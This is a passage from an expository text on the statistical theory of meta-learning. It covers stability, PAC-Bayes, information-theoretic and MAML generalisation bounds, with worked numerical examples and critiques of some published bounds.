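n of order b tasks, and m of order a + b/n samples of each.

Suppose that b = 100,000 and a = 50. A learner with one task needs on the order of 100,050 samples. If 1,000 tasks share the features, each task needs on the order of 150 samples. With 100,000 tasks, each needs on the order of 51, hardly more than if the right features were known in advance. A new task then needs on the order of 50 samples, since only its head remains to be learned.

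To do well on the n training tasks, m of order a + b/n samples per task is enough, and for features with yes-or-no outputs Baxter proves a lower bound that matches up to a logarithmic factor. The condition on n extends the guarantee to new tasks. Baxter found no matching lower bound for this condition, and he suspected that order b tasks was far too many. In his experiment with Japanese characters, 400 training characters were enough for a feature network with several hundred thousand weights. Later theorems confirm his suspicion for linear features, where far fewer tasks are enough if they are varied enough.

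### Algorithmic stability

Capacities describe everything the learner could have chosen, while Maurer's other method uses only how much the learner's output changes when its data change. An adaptation rule is *uniformly β-stable* if removing any one data point from any sample changes the loss of W on every data point by at most β.

Stability limits the sample-level error. Removing one point changes the risk of W by at most β, so the risk after adapting to m samples is at most β above the risk after adapting to m−1, which the leave-one-out score estimates without bias. Putting the removed point back changes its own loss by at most β, so the expected average loss on the sample is at most β below the expected leave-one-out score. Adding the two gaps gives a sample-level error of at most 2β.

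The same idea works one level up. Suppose that leaving out one training task changes the score of the learned rule on any sample by at most β′, and that the loss lies between 0 and M. Maurer's Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

L_𝒯(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + 2β′ + (4nβ′ + M) √(ln(1/δ)/2n) + 2β.

The right-hand side is useful if β′ falls faster than 1/√n and β falls to zero as m grows. Bounds for a single task usually have an extra term of order 1/√m, because they must hold for the particular sample. The meta-risk averages over samples, so that term disappears.

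For example, suppose each task is to predict a number between 0 and 1 under squared loss, and W is the midpoint between the sample mean and θ, the average of all the training data. Removing one of m data points moves the sample mean by at most 1/m, so W moves by at most 1/(2m) and the loss changes by at most 1/m. This gives β = 1/m, and the same reasoning gives β′ = 1/n. With M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the sample-level and task-level errors to 0.1 each with 20 samples per task and about 3,800 tasks, respectively.

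For this rule the sample-level error is exactly the noise variance divided by m, and a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼. With 20 samples the error is therefore at most 0.0125, an eighth of the theorem's bound. The bound is looser because its proof uses no property of the rule except its stability.

### Sharper stability bounds

The weak spot in Maurer's theorem is the product 4nβ′ × √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which grows like √n · β′. If β′ is 1/√n, this product stays at about 4.9 for δ = 0.05 however many tasks there are, and the bound is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1. Wang and Arora (2024), in *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning*, carry over a better inequality for single tasks, proved in 2020, and replace the factor √n with ln n. Up to constants, the gap is then at most

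β′ ln n ln(1/δ) + M √(ln(1/δ)/n) + β.

With β′ = 1/√n, this does go to zero as n grows.

Guan, Liu and Lu (2022), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Modern Meta Learning Algorithms*, had already made the same improvement for training with split samples, where β also drops out. Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning*, had shown that splitting also removes the term 2β from Maurer's original theorem. Guan and colleagues conclude that splitting is better than scoring on the whole sample when m is 5 or 10, because bounds for the unsplit score contain a term of order 1/m or 1/√m. But they compare bounds on the gap, which leave out any harm from adapting on fewer points. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also doubted that m drops out. They expected it to still affect the bound through the constants, since larger samples tend to make the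 training objective better behaved.

The remaining term, of order 1/√n, cannot be improved in general. The rule that always predicts 0 is perfectly stable, and its empirical meta-risk still fluctuates by 1/(2√n). Guan and colleagues obtain a faster rate of order (ln n)/n with an extra assumption about curvature, under which the gradient of the loss can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Their bound has the form

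L_𝒯(θ) ≤ (1 + c) L̂(θ) + C (1 + 1/c) (ln n)/n,

where c is any positive number and C collects the constants and the dependence on δ. The fast rate therefore helps mainly when the empirical meta-risk is close to zero. If it is 0.2, then choosing c = 0.1 adds 0.02, and no number of tasks removes that.

Wang and Arora introduce *uniform meta-stability*, which limits the change in loss when one training task and one data point of the new task are both replaced. They derive a bound from it in which the 1/√n term becomes 1/√(nm), so more samples per task would make up for having few tasks. This cannot be right as a general theorem. The rule that always predicts 0 has a meta-stability of exactly zero, so for large m their bound would put its meta-risk of 0.5 close to the empirical value, or at least within a constant factor of it. But with three training tasks, all the labels are 0 with probability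 1/8, and the empirical meta-risk is then zero for every m. The proof treats the nm data points as if they gave nm independent terms, but points from the same task have that task in common. The 1/√n version quoted above avoids this problem.

A learner's stability depends on how it trains. For convex losses with kinks, trained with a constant step size for at least n steps, Guan and colleagues prove that β′ does not shrink as tasks are added, so stability gives no useful guarantee. *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the number of adaptation steps within each task. With ordinary gradient steps, one term of the paper's bound grows with the number of steps and another falls, so an intermediate number is best. With proximal steps, which keep W close to its previous value, more steps only help.

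### Tasks that overlap

Every bound so far assumes independent tasks. Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that the training tasks in the usual benchmarks are not independent, because they are all sampled from one pool of labelled images. A pool of 64 classes yields more than 7.6 million different five-class tasks, but these tasks all use the same 64 classes.

Guan and colleagues extend Maurer's theorem to dependent tasks using a graph whose edges join tasks that may influence each other. The bound grows as the graph contains more dependence. If n tasks fall into independent groups of ten, with arbitrary dependence inside each group, the main term is what n/10 independent tasks would give. If every task can depend on every other, the bound is vacuous for any n. So for a guarantee about new classes, n should be closer to the number of classes than to the number of tasks the program can generate.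 Similarly, when each task is a person, as in the personalised systems that Al-Shedivat and colleagues have in mind, the number of available tasks is the number of people who have contributed data.

### A small gap does not mean a low risk

These theorems bound only the gap, which can be small even for a poor rule, as it was for the learner that always output θ₀ + 10. Whether a low risk is possible depends on the family from which the learner chooses θ. Baxter calls the choice of family the *hyper-bias* and describes two extremes, in both of which the family contains just one set of candidates and there is nothing to learn across tasks. New tasks are as hard as ever if that set holds every possible function, but easy if it is small and happens to suit every task. Useful families lie in between. Baxter argues that designing one is usually easier than choosing the right bias directly, since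 the designer only has to assume that good features exist and that a network of a certain size can represent them.

Making an algorithm more stable can raise its risk. Maurer applies his theory to linear regression with a penalty of λ on the squared size of W, for which β = 2/(λm). Doubling λ halves the sample-level error, but it also pulls W harder towards zero, away from the solutions of the individual tasks. When the pull is towards a learned centre, Wang and Arora's bound on the excess risk contains the term λσ², where σ² is the average squared distance between the centre and the best parameters for each training task. With a very large λ, the guarantee is almost perfect, but the rule returns practically the same W for every task. Reducing the bound on the gap is worthwhile only if the empirical meta-risk does not rise by more.

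### Averages and single tasks

Baxter's Markov limit on the share of bad tasks depends on the true average error, for which the learner has only an upper bound. If the empirical meta-risk is 0.05 and the theorem holds with ε = 0.1, the average error over new tasks is at most 0.15, so the share of tasks with an error of 50% or more is at most 0.15/0.5, or 30%. Without further assumptions, no smaller limit is possible, because 30% of tasks might have an error of exactly 50% and the rest none. For an error of 15% or more, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. In Baxter's version, each task's error is that of the best candidate in the set.

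More training tasks reduce ε, which in this example can bring the limit from 30% down to 10%. They cannot remove the bad tasks if those are part of the environment. For example, a rule that suggests prescriptions could have an average error of 5% over patients because it is wrong half the time for one patient in ten. Training on a million patients would only make the estimate of that 5% more accurate.

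A guarantee for one particular task requires data from that task. Baxter proves separately that once θ has fixed the set of candidates, enough samples from a task ensure that every candidate's empirical risk is close to its true risk. This holds for any task, including one that the environment would never produce. The learner can therefore detect failure, because if even the best candidate has a high loss on a large sample, the set contains no good solution for this task. But the learner needs as many samples as any ordinary learner with that set. For a thousand candidates, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inequality that gave 496 tasks now gives 496 samples, all from the new task. A few-shot learner has far fewer, so it can rely only on the guarantee for the average over tasks.

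## Bounds that depend on the data: PAC-Bayes and mutual information

Baxter's capacities and Maurer's stability constants do not depend on the data, so they give the same guarantee whether the training tasks are nearly identical or have little in common. PAC-Bayes replaces these quantities with a KL divergence that the learner can compute from its own results. Information-theoretic bounds use a measure of how much information θ contains about the particular tasks it was learned from.

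### The cost of moving away from a prior

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a learner that starts from a prior P over W and draws a new W from its posterior Q for each prediction. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, start from a version that follows from a 2004 result of Maurer's. With probability at least 1−δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

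risk of Q ≤ empirical risk of Q + √((D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

The proof begins with a W that does not depend on the sample. The gap Δ between its risk and its empirical risk is usually of order 1/√m, and the average of exp(2mΔ²) over samples is at most 2√m. This limit still holds after also averaging over W drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ over samples, the average of exp(2mΔ²) under P is therefore at most 2√m/δ. The proof then accounts for choosing W after seeing the data by adding a KL divergence. For any function f, the average of f under Q is at most D(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Setting f = 2mΔ² limits the average of Δ² under Q, which gives the bound.

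Suppose the prior gives equal probability to a thousand candidates and the learner picks one of them, so D(Q‖P) = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. With 100 data points and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.22 from the simple bound for a thousand candidates. If the prior had given half its probability to the chosen candidate, the divergence would be ln 2 and the square root 0.18. A good prior thus works like a short list of candidates, except that the learner can still pick an unlikely one and get a looser bound.

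The logarithm in the bound remains even if the posterior equals the prior. It contributes 0.17 for 100 samples and 0.67 for five, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a single task with five samples, however good the prior.

### Learning the prior from other tasks

Pentina and Lampert proposed a two-level version in 2014. In their setting θ determines a prior P_θ, and the adaptation rule combines P_θ with the sample of task i to produce a posterior Qᵢ. It could, for instance, return the posterior that minimises the right-hand side of the one-task bound. The learner returns a distribution ρ over θ, the *hyper-posterior*, and pays for its distance from a *hyper-prior* π that it fixed before seeing any task. A theorem of Zakerinia and colleagues contains the following bound for this setting. With probability at least 1−δ, every ρ satisfies

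L_𝒯(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √((D(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ)) / 2n) + √((D(ρ‖π) + Σᵢ E_θ D(Qᵢ‖P_θ) + ln(8nm/δ) + 1) / 2nm),

where L_𝒯(ρ) and L̂(ρ) are the meta-risks averaged over θ from ρ.

The square root with 2n is the task-level term. It contains the penalty for using the data to choose θ, and only adding tasks reduces this term. The square root with 2nm is the sample-level term, which bounds how far the training losses understate the true risks on the same tasks. It contains the sum of the n divergences of the task posteriors from the shared prior. Because this sum is divided by 2nm, it contributes the average divergence per task divided by 2m inside the root.

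Learning the prior can tighten the bound, as an example shows. Let W consist of two weights, and let the posteriors be Gaussians of width 1 whose centres all lie at distance 1 from their average, which lies at distance 10 from zero. There are 100 tasks with 100 samples each, and δ = 0.05. With a fixed prior of width 1 around zero, the divergence averages 50.5 per task, and the two terms of the bound add up to 0.69. Suppose instead that θ is the centre of the prior, with a wide hyper-prior (width 10 around zero) and a hyper-posterior of width 1 around the average centre. The divergence per task then falls to 1.5. Learning θ adds the divergence D(ρ‖π) = 4.1, which raises the task-level term from 0.18 to 0.23, but the sample-level term falls from 0.50 to 0.09, so the total falls to 0.32.

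With very small samples, a tight bound of this kind allows little adaptation. For m = 5 and unlimited tasks, the sample-level term tends to √(average divergence/10). To bring it down to 0.1, the posteriors may diverge from the prior by only 0.1 on average. At that divergence, the total variation distance is at most about 0.22, so the learner has hardly adapted to its five examples. We can therefore use the bound to guarantee good few-shot performance only if the learned prior already performs well with little adaptation.

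### Learning whole algorithms

This setting requires θ to be a prior over W, which excludes learned feature maps and networks that output the weights of another network. Zakerinia and colleagues therefore let θ stand for any learning algorithm, so that ρ is a distribution over algorithms. Some of the candidates could be neural networks and others decision trees.

The sample-level term still needs a prior over W, but this prior is now only a device in the proof. The learner may choose it after seeing the data, and may choose a different one for each algorithm, if it adds the KL divergence for that choice under the square root that contains 2nm. New tasks never use this prior. It only has to describe the posteriors of the observed tasks, so its contribution to the bound shrinks as the total number of data points grows. In the example with two weights, a rule that produced the same posteriors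 without a learned centre would keep the sample-level term of 0.09, but its task-level term would go back to 0.18.

For simple linear classifiers with two weights and five samples per task, the computed bound fell below 1 at ten training tasks, while five earlier bounds, including Pentina and Lampert's, were vacuous with fewer than twenty. The guarantee is still very weak, because with ten tasks of five samples and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic terms alone contribute 0.84, before the empirical loss and any divergence are added.

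### Training on the bound

Because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every ρ and every posterior at once, a learner can minimise the bound's right-hand side and the guarantee still applies to the result. Amit and Meir designed an algorithm that does this for neural networks in 2018. They tested it on handwritten digits, with tasks that shuffled some of the pixels in one experiment and permuted the ten labels in another.

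Zakerinia and colleagues repeated these experiments with ten training tasks of 600 images each and measured the error on new tasks with 100 images. Networks that learned each new task from scratch had an error of 28.9% with shuffled pixels and 19.6% with permuted labels. Amit and Meir's objective reduced these to 9.9% and 13.7%. Their prior is both the starting point for training and the centre towards which the penalty pulls the network. The framework with whole algorithms allows a different distribution for each role. Using separate distributions made no difference for shuffled pixels, where training made the two almost identical. For permuted labels, it reduced the error to 7.9%.

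A better bound does not always give a better objective. In 2022, Rezazadeh and, separately, Guan and Lu published further PAC-Bayes bounds for meta-learning. In the same comparison, the objectives based on these bounds had errors of about 90% with permuted labels, no better than guessing among ten digits.

None of these objectives could have certified the accuracy the networks reached. With ten training tasks and δ = 0.05, the task-level term in the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues is at least 0.53, even if ρ equals π, while their networks had an error of 8 to 10%. The KL penalty can still help training, because it favours posteriors close to a shared distribution.

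### Stability within each task

*Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* keeps PAC-Bayes for the task level but replaces the sample-level divergences with a stability constant β like Maurer's:

L_𝒯(ρ) ≤ L̂(ρ) + √((D(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n) + β.

Here ρ is a distribution over starting points for gradient descent. Changing one data point barely changes the W reached after a few small steps from a given starting point, so fast adaptation makes β small. If each training task also has m′ points that are used for the score but not for adaptation, the last term shrinks to βm/(m+m′).

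The paper describes its results for this method, PAC-BUS, as the first numerical values for a proposed meta-learning bound. In the disc problem, each task is to classify points by whether they lie inside a smaller disc, and the learner adapts to ten examples. In the sentence problem, the learner sorts sentences from Wikipedia into four classes. The loss is a version of cross-entropy that lies between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.01. All methods used held-out data to choose a prior before minimising their bounds.

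| Problem | Method | Computed bound | Measured loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | Amit and Meir | 1.05 | 0.165 |
| Disc | Yin and colleagues | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| Disc | PAC-BUS | 0.221 | 0.166 |
| Sentences, one example per class | Yin and colleagues | 0.740 | 0.392 |
| Sentences, one example per class | PAC-BUS | 0.500 | 0.392 |
| Sentences, five examples per class | PAC-BUS | 0.510 | 0.390 |

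The value of 1.05 is vacuous, and it is only an estimate because the calculation left out a correction for sampling from the posterior that the other values include. PAC-BUS has by far the tightest bounds, a third above the measured loss in the disc problem and about 30% above it for sentences. But the three methods have almost the same measured loss, so the tighter bounds did not come with a better learner. On sentences, the PAC-BUS bound became slightly worse with more examples.

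For handwritten characters and a deep convolutional network, the PAC-BUS bound was vacuous, partly because the KL divergence grows with the number of weights. The paper then dropped the guarantee and used the two penalties with adjustable strengths. It tested them on tasks where each character always keeps the same class number, so a network can memorise the classes instead of adapting. With 20 classes and one example of each, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 23.4% for MAML and 84.2% for the penalty of Yin and colleagues.

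### Fast rates and unequal samples

The square-root bounds add the same allowance to every empirical risk, although an error rate near zero fluctuates much less than one near a half. *Fast-rate* bounds take this into account. They use the binary KL divergence kl(q|p), which is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability p. For a single task, with probability at least 1−δ,

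kl(empirical risk | risk) ≤ (D(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

and the certificate is the largest risk that satisfies this inequality. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.02. The square-root bound then adds 0.1 to any empirical risk. The fast-rate bound turns an empirical risk of 0 into 0.02, but an empirical risk of 0.2 into 0.287, hardly better than 0.3.

Earlier fast-rate bounds for several tasks required the same number of samples from each. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, show that the earlier proof technique, applied to unequal samples, gives a rate that depends on the smallest sample, so one task with few data points would weaken the guarantee for all the others. They instead bound the sum Σᵢ mᵢ kl(r̂ᵢ|rᵢ), where mᵢ is the sample size of task i and r̂ᵢ and rᵢ are its empirical and true risk. A numerical search then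 finds the largest average risk that this bound allows.

When tasks have different numbers of samples, we must also choose how to weight them in the average, a choice that makes no difference when the numbers are equal. If each task is a customer and all customers matter equally, every task should get the same weight. If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible overall, tasks with more data should get more weight, since they will probably produce more of the future data too. Zakerinia and Lampert prove bounds for both averages.

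The fast-rate argument also gives a bound for new tasks when applied at the task level, with the certified average risk on the training tasks replacing the empirical risk and n replacing m. In the two-weight example, with D(ρ‖π) = 4.1 and 100 tasks, a certified risk of 0.05 on the training tasks gives a bound of 0.215 on new tasks. The square-root bound would be 0.28.

However, the paper computes values only for the training tasks. One data set has 953 two-class tasks with 102 to 22,530 training samples each. With all tasks weighted equally, linear classifiers had a training error of 21.4%. The standard bound was 38.8%, the new one was 38.0%, and the old technique with the smallest sample gave 71.0%. Adding a multiple of the label to the inputs made the tasks easier and reduced the training error to 1.1%. The standard bound was then 18.7% and the new one 13.6%. When tasks with more data got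 more weight, the new bound on the easier tasks was 5.9% and the training error was 1.7%.

They also bounded the error of an image network with about 5.5 million parameters, pretrained on a large image collection and then adapted within a small subspace of its weights. A short code can therefore describe each adapted network. If the prior gives a network with a code of b bits a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, the KL divergence is about b ln 2, however many weights the network has. For tasks with three classes of everyday images each, the bound was about 27%, compared with 31% for the standard bound. For harder tasks with ten classes each, both were about 59%. All these bounds are non-vacuous, but the tables list no test errors beside them, and bounds for new tasks would need an additional task-level term.

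### What θ reveals about the training tasks

The *mutual information* I(θ; Z₁…Zₙ) measures how much information θ contains about the n training samples. It is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of θ and the samples from the distribution they would have if θ came from an independent run on other data. The mutual information is zero if the learner ignores the data, and at most ln K if the learner picks θ from a list of K values.

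The best possible hyper-prior π is the average of all the hyper-posteriors that the learner might return. With this choice, the average of D(ρ‖π) over the training data equals the mutual information. Information-theoretic bounds are therefore closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, but they usually limit only the average gap over many sets of training tasks. A learner ordinarily cannot compute them from its own data, because the ideal hyper-prior depends on the unknown environment.

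For a loss between 0 and 1, Jose and Simeone bound the absolute value of the average meta-generalisation error by

√(I(θ; Z₁…Zₙ) / 2n)

if the learner scores each task on data that it did not use for adaptation. If it adapts and scores on the same data, they add a sample-level term,

E_τ √(I(W; Z | τ) / 2m),

which measures how much W reveals about the sample of its own task.

These expressions are infinite for many ordinary learners. In the Gaussian example, θ is the exact average of the training data, which are continuous, so its mutual information with them is infinite. Jose and Simeone avoid this by treating tasks one at a time. They replace the task-level term with the average over i of √(I(θ; Zᵢ)/2), and treat the data points within a task the same way. Each of the n tasks has little influence on the average, so I(θ; Zᵢ) is only ½ ln(n/(n−1)). For ten tasks and a loss capped and rescaled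 to lie between 0 and 1, the task-level term is 0.16. With four samples per task and an accurately learned θ, the sample-level term is 0.27.

### Guessing which tasks the learner used

*Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) uses *conditional* mutual information. The setup has n pairs of tasks, with m pairs of data points for each task. Coin flips decide which task of each pair the learner trains on and which data point of each pair it gets. The conditional mutual information measures how much seeing θ helps an observer who knows all the data work out how the coins fell. It is finite for every learner because n flips contain at most n ln 2 nats of information.

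Their two-step bound has a task-level term √(2I/n), where I is the information θ gives about the n task flips, and a matching sample-level term that depends on m. The bound can be finite and still vacuous. If θ determines every task flip, the task-level term is √(2 ln 2), about 1.18.

The paper tightens this bound by letting the observer see only the losses, not θ and W. Networks with different weights but the same losses then count as the same, and an observer who sees less cannot learn more about the flips. The paper contains no computed values. It aims to show that such bounds can reproduce results from classical learning theory, including bounds for shared features.

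### Dividing by n or by nm

Hellström and Durisi also derive a one-step bound that treats both levels together. In the form that uses the complete training set, it divides the information in θ by nm instead of n. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds of this form for several measures of information. It gives their rate as 1/√(nm) and presents this as an improvement on the 1/√n + 1/√m of two-step bounds.

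Like Wang and Arora's 1/√(nm) bound, such a bound cannot hold in general. Suppose again that half of the tasks in the environment have only the label 0 and half only the label 1, but that the rule now ignores its sample and predicts a learned θ, either 0 or 1. With 25 training tasks, the learner sets θ to the label of the majority. Its error on new tasks is 50%, but its error on the training tasks averages 41.9%, because the majority label covers more than half of them. The average gap is 0.081, however many samples each task has.

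This θ contains one bit of information, or ln 2 nats, and W reveals nothing beyond it. The bound of Jose and Simeone divides by n and gives √(ln 2/50) ≈ 0.12, which is correctly above the true gap of 0.081. The version of Wen and colleagues divides by nm, so with 100 samples per task it gives 0.012, about seven times smaller than the gap. The corresponding bound of Hellström and Durisi has a larger constant and gives at most 0.024. These last two bounds go to zero as m grows, while the gap stays the same.

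The error is in the step from single data points to the complete training set. All m data points of a task share the coin flip that decided whether the learner trained on that task. Adding up the information for each data point counts the information about this flip m times, but the information about the complete set of flips includes it only once. The step would be valid if the flips for different data points were independent.

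Wen and colleagues criticise earlier work on the grounds that the two-step bounds require θ and W to be independent and the one-step bounds require θ to be independent of the samples. They do not mention independence among the samples of one task, on which the rate depends.

| Bound | Divides the information or divergence for θ by | Treatment of one task's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Zakerinia and colleagues | n, but nm for the auxiliary prior | they share a task |
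| PAC-BUS | n | they share a task |
| Jose and Simeone | n | they share a task |
| Hellström and Durisi, two steps | n | they share a task |
| Hellström and Durisi and Wen and colleagues, complete training set | nm | as if independent |
| The same two papers, one data point at a time | neither: an average of nm separate terms | they share a task |

The bounds in the last row are consistent with the example. With a single training task, the learner has a training error of zero and an error of 50% on new tasks, and one of Wen and colleagues' bounds for learners with zero training error equals exactly 0.5 for every m. This bound is an average over nm data points, but it does not fall as 1/(nm), because each data point alone gives as much information about the choice of task as all of them together.

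Dividing by nm is valid when bounding how well the adapted parameters do on fresh data from the training tasks, because all nm data points are independent once the tasks are fixed. Zakerinia and colleagues can therefore divide by nm in their sample-level term, but they still need a separate term with n for new tasks.

### When the information equals the error

Wen and colleagues also look only at losses. Their tightest bounds use the information that the difference between two losses gives about a single coin flip. One loss is on a training point, and the other is on a held-out point from a held-out task. The loss difference and the coin flip are both single numbers, so this information is much easier to estimate than the information in millions of weights. They report that their bounds are close to the measured gap on synthetic and real data.

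For a 0-1 loss and a learner with no training errors, the bound becomes an equality, and the population meta-risk is the average of this information divided by ln 2. If the held-out prediction is wrong, one loss is 1 and the other 0, so their difference determines the coin flip and the information is ln 2. If the prediction is right, both losses are 0 whatever the coin flip, so the information is 0. On average, the information is therefore ln 2 times the error rate.

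This equation is not useful as a certificate, because computing it requires losses on held-out tasks, which could be used to measure the error directly. The looser bounds in terms of θ explain more because they connect the gap to a property of the training procedure. They imply, for example, that adding noise to θ, so that it contains less information about the training tasks, will shrink the gap. PAC-Bayes bounds are better suited to certification because the learner can compute them from the training data alone.

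### How similar the tasks are

None of these information-theoretic bounds contains an explicit measure of how much the tasks differ. One reason is that they bound an average in which positive and negative gaps cancel. For example, if half of the tasks have only the label 1 and the rest have only the label 0, the rule that always predicts 0 has an average gap of zero, but its error on each new task is about 50 percentage points above or below its training error.

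Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, therefore bound the average *absolute* gap between particular training tasks and a particular new task. Let ε be the average KL divergence between the distributions of m-point samples from two randomly chosen tasks. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

(1/n) Σᵢ √((I(θ; Zᵢ | τ₁…τₙ) + ε) / 2) + a sample-level term,

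where the information is conditional on the training tasks τ₁…τₙ. More tasks reduce the information in θ but not ε. If the tasks differ more, the learner needs more of them to reach a given value of the bound, and once √(ε/2) exceeds that value, no number of tasks is enough.

In the Gaussian example, ε is m times the variance of the task means divided by the noise variance. With four samples, ε is 1 and the bound cannot fall below 0.71. With eight samples, ε is 2 and the bound is vacuous. More data per task makes the bound worse because larger samples from two different tasks are easier to tell apart. The paper also gives a version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the KL divergence but never exceeds ln 2, so it stays finite even when two tasks produce entirely different data. At its maximum, this version gives 1.18.

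The bound is thus informative only for very similar tasks, but the average absolute gap and the ordinary average gap did behave differently in a simulation of linear regression with a learned centre, four training tasks and six samples per task. As the tasks became more spread out, the average absolute gap grew while the ordinary average gap hardly changed.

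## Bounds for adaptation by gradient descent

The theorems above either allow any adaptation rule or describe the rule only by one stability constant. MAML's rule is a gradient step from a shared starting point, so the loss function and the step sizes determine that constant. Several papers calculate it.

### The two updates

For each training task i, MAML draws a batch Dᵢ of K data points and computes

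Wᵢ = θ − α ∇L̂(θ, Dᵢ),

where L̂(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on the points in D, and α is the inner step size. It then draws a second batch Dᵢ′ from the same task and moves θ a small step against the gradient of the loss of Wᵢ on that batch. By the chain rule, this outer gradient is

(I − α ∇²L̂(θ, Dᵢ)) ∇L̂(Wᵢ, Dᵢ′).

The second factor is the ordinary gradient at Wᵢ. The first factor contains second derivatives because changing θ also changes the gradient that the inner step subtracts. With a single parameter, the first factor is 1 − αh, where h is the *curvature*, or second derivative, of the loss.

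In the earlier example with losses ½W² and (W−1)² and a step size of ½, the second loss has curvature 2, so its factor is zero and that task doesn't affect θ. The first loss has curvature 1 and contributes a gradient of θ/4, so gradient descent moves θ towards 0. With several inner steps, each task's outer gradient contains one curvature factor per step.

MAML's objective for task i is the expected loss after one step on K fresh samples:

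Fᵢ(θ) = E_D E_z ℓ(θ − (α/K) Σ_{z′∈D} ∇ℓ(θ, z′), z).

Until now, m was the number of samples from each training task and also from a new task. Here a new task has only K samples, while each training task may have many more.

### Test tasks that the learner has seen before

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, study *recurring* tasks, where the test task is chosen at random from the n training tasks and comes with fresh data. For example, a phone keyboard may have to adapt again to a user whose data helped train it. The target is F(θ), the average of F₁(θ) to Fₙ(θ), which does not involve the environment.

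Each training task has m points for adaptation and another m for scoring. The empirical objective F̂ averages over every way of choosing K of the adaptation points. For m = 20 and K = 5 there are 15,504 ways, so MAML samples them at random. The test error of the learned value θ̂ splits into three parts:

F(θ̂) − min F = [F(θ̂) − F̂(θ̂)] + [F̂(θ̂) − min F̂] + [min F̂ − min F].

The first bracket is the generalisation error and the second is the training error. The third is at most zero on average, because min F̂ is no higher than F̂ at the θ that minimises F, and the average of that value is min F.

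The theorem requires a loss whose curvature lies between c > 0 and H in every direction, which makes it *strongly convex* and *smooth*. The norm of its gradient must be at most G, and its curvature must change at a rate of at most R. The inner step size α must be at most 1/(2H) and at most c/(8RG).

The limit on α keeps the objective convex. With one parameter, let a be the loss on the adaptation batch and s the loss on a scoring point. The curvature of the loss after adaptation, as a function of θ, is

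s″(W)(1 − αa″(θ))² − α s′(W) a‴(θ).

The first term is at least c/4, and the second is at most αRG, which is no more than c/8. The objective therefore has a curvature of at least c/8 and a single minimum. Under these conditions, the training error after T outer steps is of order (ln T)/T, which is negligible for large enough T. With a larger step size α, the second term could outweigh the first and create several minima.

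### Exchanging K points at once

Uniform stability measures the effect of changing one data point, but a single test of θ uses K + 1 points, K to adapt and one to score. Fallah and colleagues therefore replace K adaptation points and one scoring point in a single training task. An algorithm is (γ, K)-stable if, for any points later used to adapt and score, this replacement changes the loss after adaptation by at most γ on average over the algorithm's random choices.

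The generalisation error is then at most γ. F evaluates θ on K + 1 fresh points, while F̂ evaluates it on K + 1 points that the learner trained on. Swapping the two groups turns one evaluation into the other, and the resulting change in θ changes the loss by at most γ.

To find γ for MAML, run it on two data sets that differ by such a replacement, with identical random choices and with one task and one scoring point per outer step. Two effects control the distance between the two values of θ:

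- The curvature of the objective pulls the two runs together. An outer step of size η shrinks the distance by a fraction of about ηc/8.
- Replaced data push the runs apart. A step uses the replaced scoring point with probability 1/(nm), and the push is then at most 8ηG. With probability 1/n the step uses the altered task, and on average a share K/m of its adaptation batch consists of replaced points. These add an average push of at most 8ηG · αHK/(nm).

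The distance stays below the level at which the pull balances the push, about 64G(1 + αHK)/(cnm). The loss after adaptation changes by at most a multiple of G per unit of distance, so

γ is of order G²(1 + αHK)/(cnm).

For a fixed small K, the rate is 1/(nm), which matches a known lower bound. The guarantee weakens as K grows, and at K = m it is only of order 1/n. Fallah and colleagues give a second bound for large K, in which a term of order α/√K can replace the one that grows with K. They do not know whether this bound is tight.

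### Why the faster rate does not carry over to new tasks

In *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) had earlier proved a bound of order 1/√n, independent of m, for smooth losses that need not be convex. For strongly convex losses, the rate improves to 1/n. Their stability constant measures the effect of replacing a task's whole data set, so a larger m cannot reduce it. Fallah and colleagues present their 1/(nm) bound as tighter, but the earlier bounds are for new tasks from 𝒯, which is a harder problem.

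The Gaussian example shows the difference. Its rule, the midpoint between θ and the sample mean, is exactly one gradient step of size ¼ on the squared loss. The learned θ is again the average of all the training data. For recurring tasks the best θ is the average of the n task means, and the learned θ misses it only because of noise in the data, which gives an excess loss of 1/(nm). For new tasks the best θ is θ₀, and the excess is 0.25/n + 1/(nm), because the n task means are themselves a random sample. With ten training tasks:

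| Samples per task | Excess loss, recurring tasks | Excess loss, new tasks from 𝒯 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.0025 | 0.0275 |
| 400 | 0.00025 | 0.02525 |

So the rate of 1/n for strongly convex losses is not a weakness of the older proof. Fallah and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated linear regression with K = 5. On recurring tasks the error fell with more tasks or more samples per task. On a new task similar to the training tasks, more tasks helped but extra samples brought little. (For dissimilar tasks, the paper has a separate bound based on total variation distance.)

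### Deep networks

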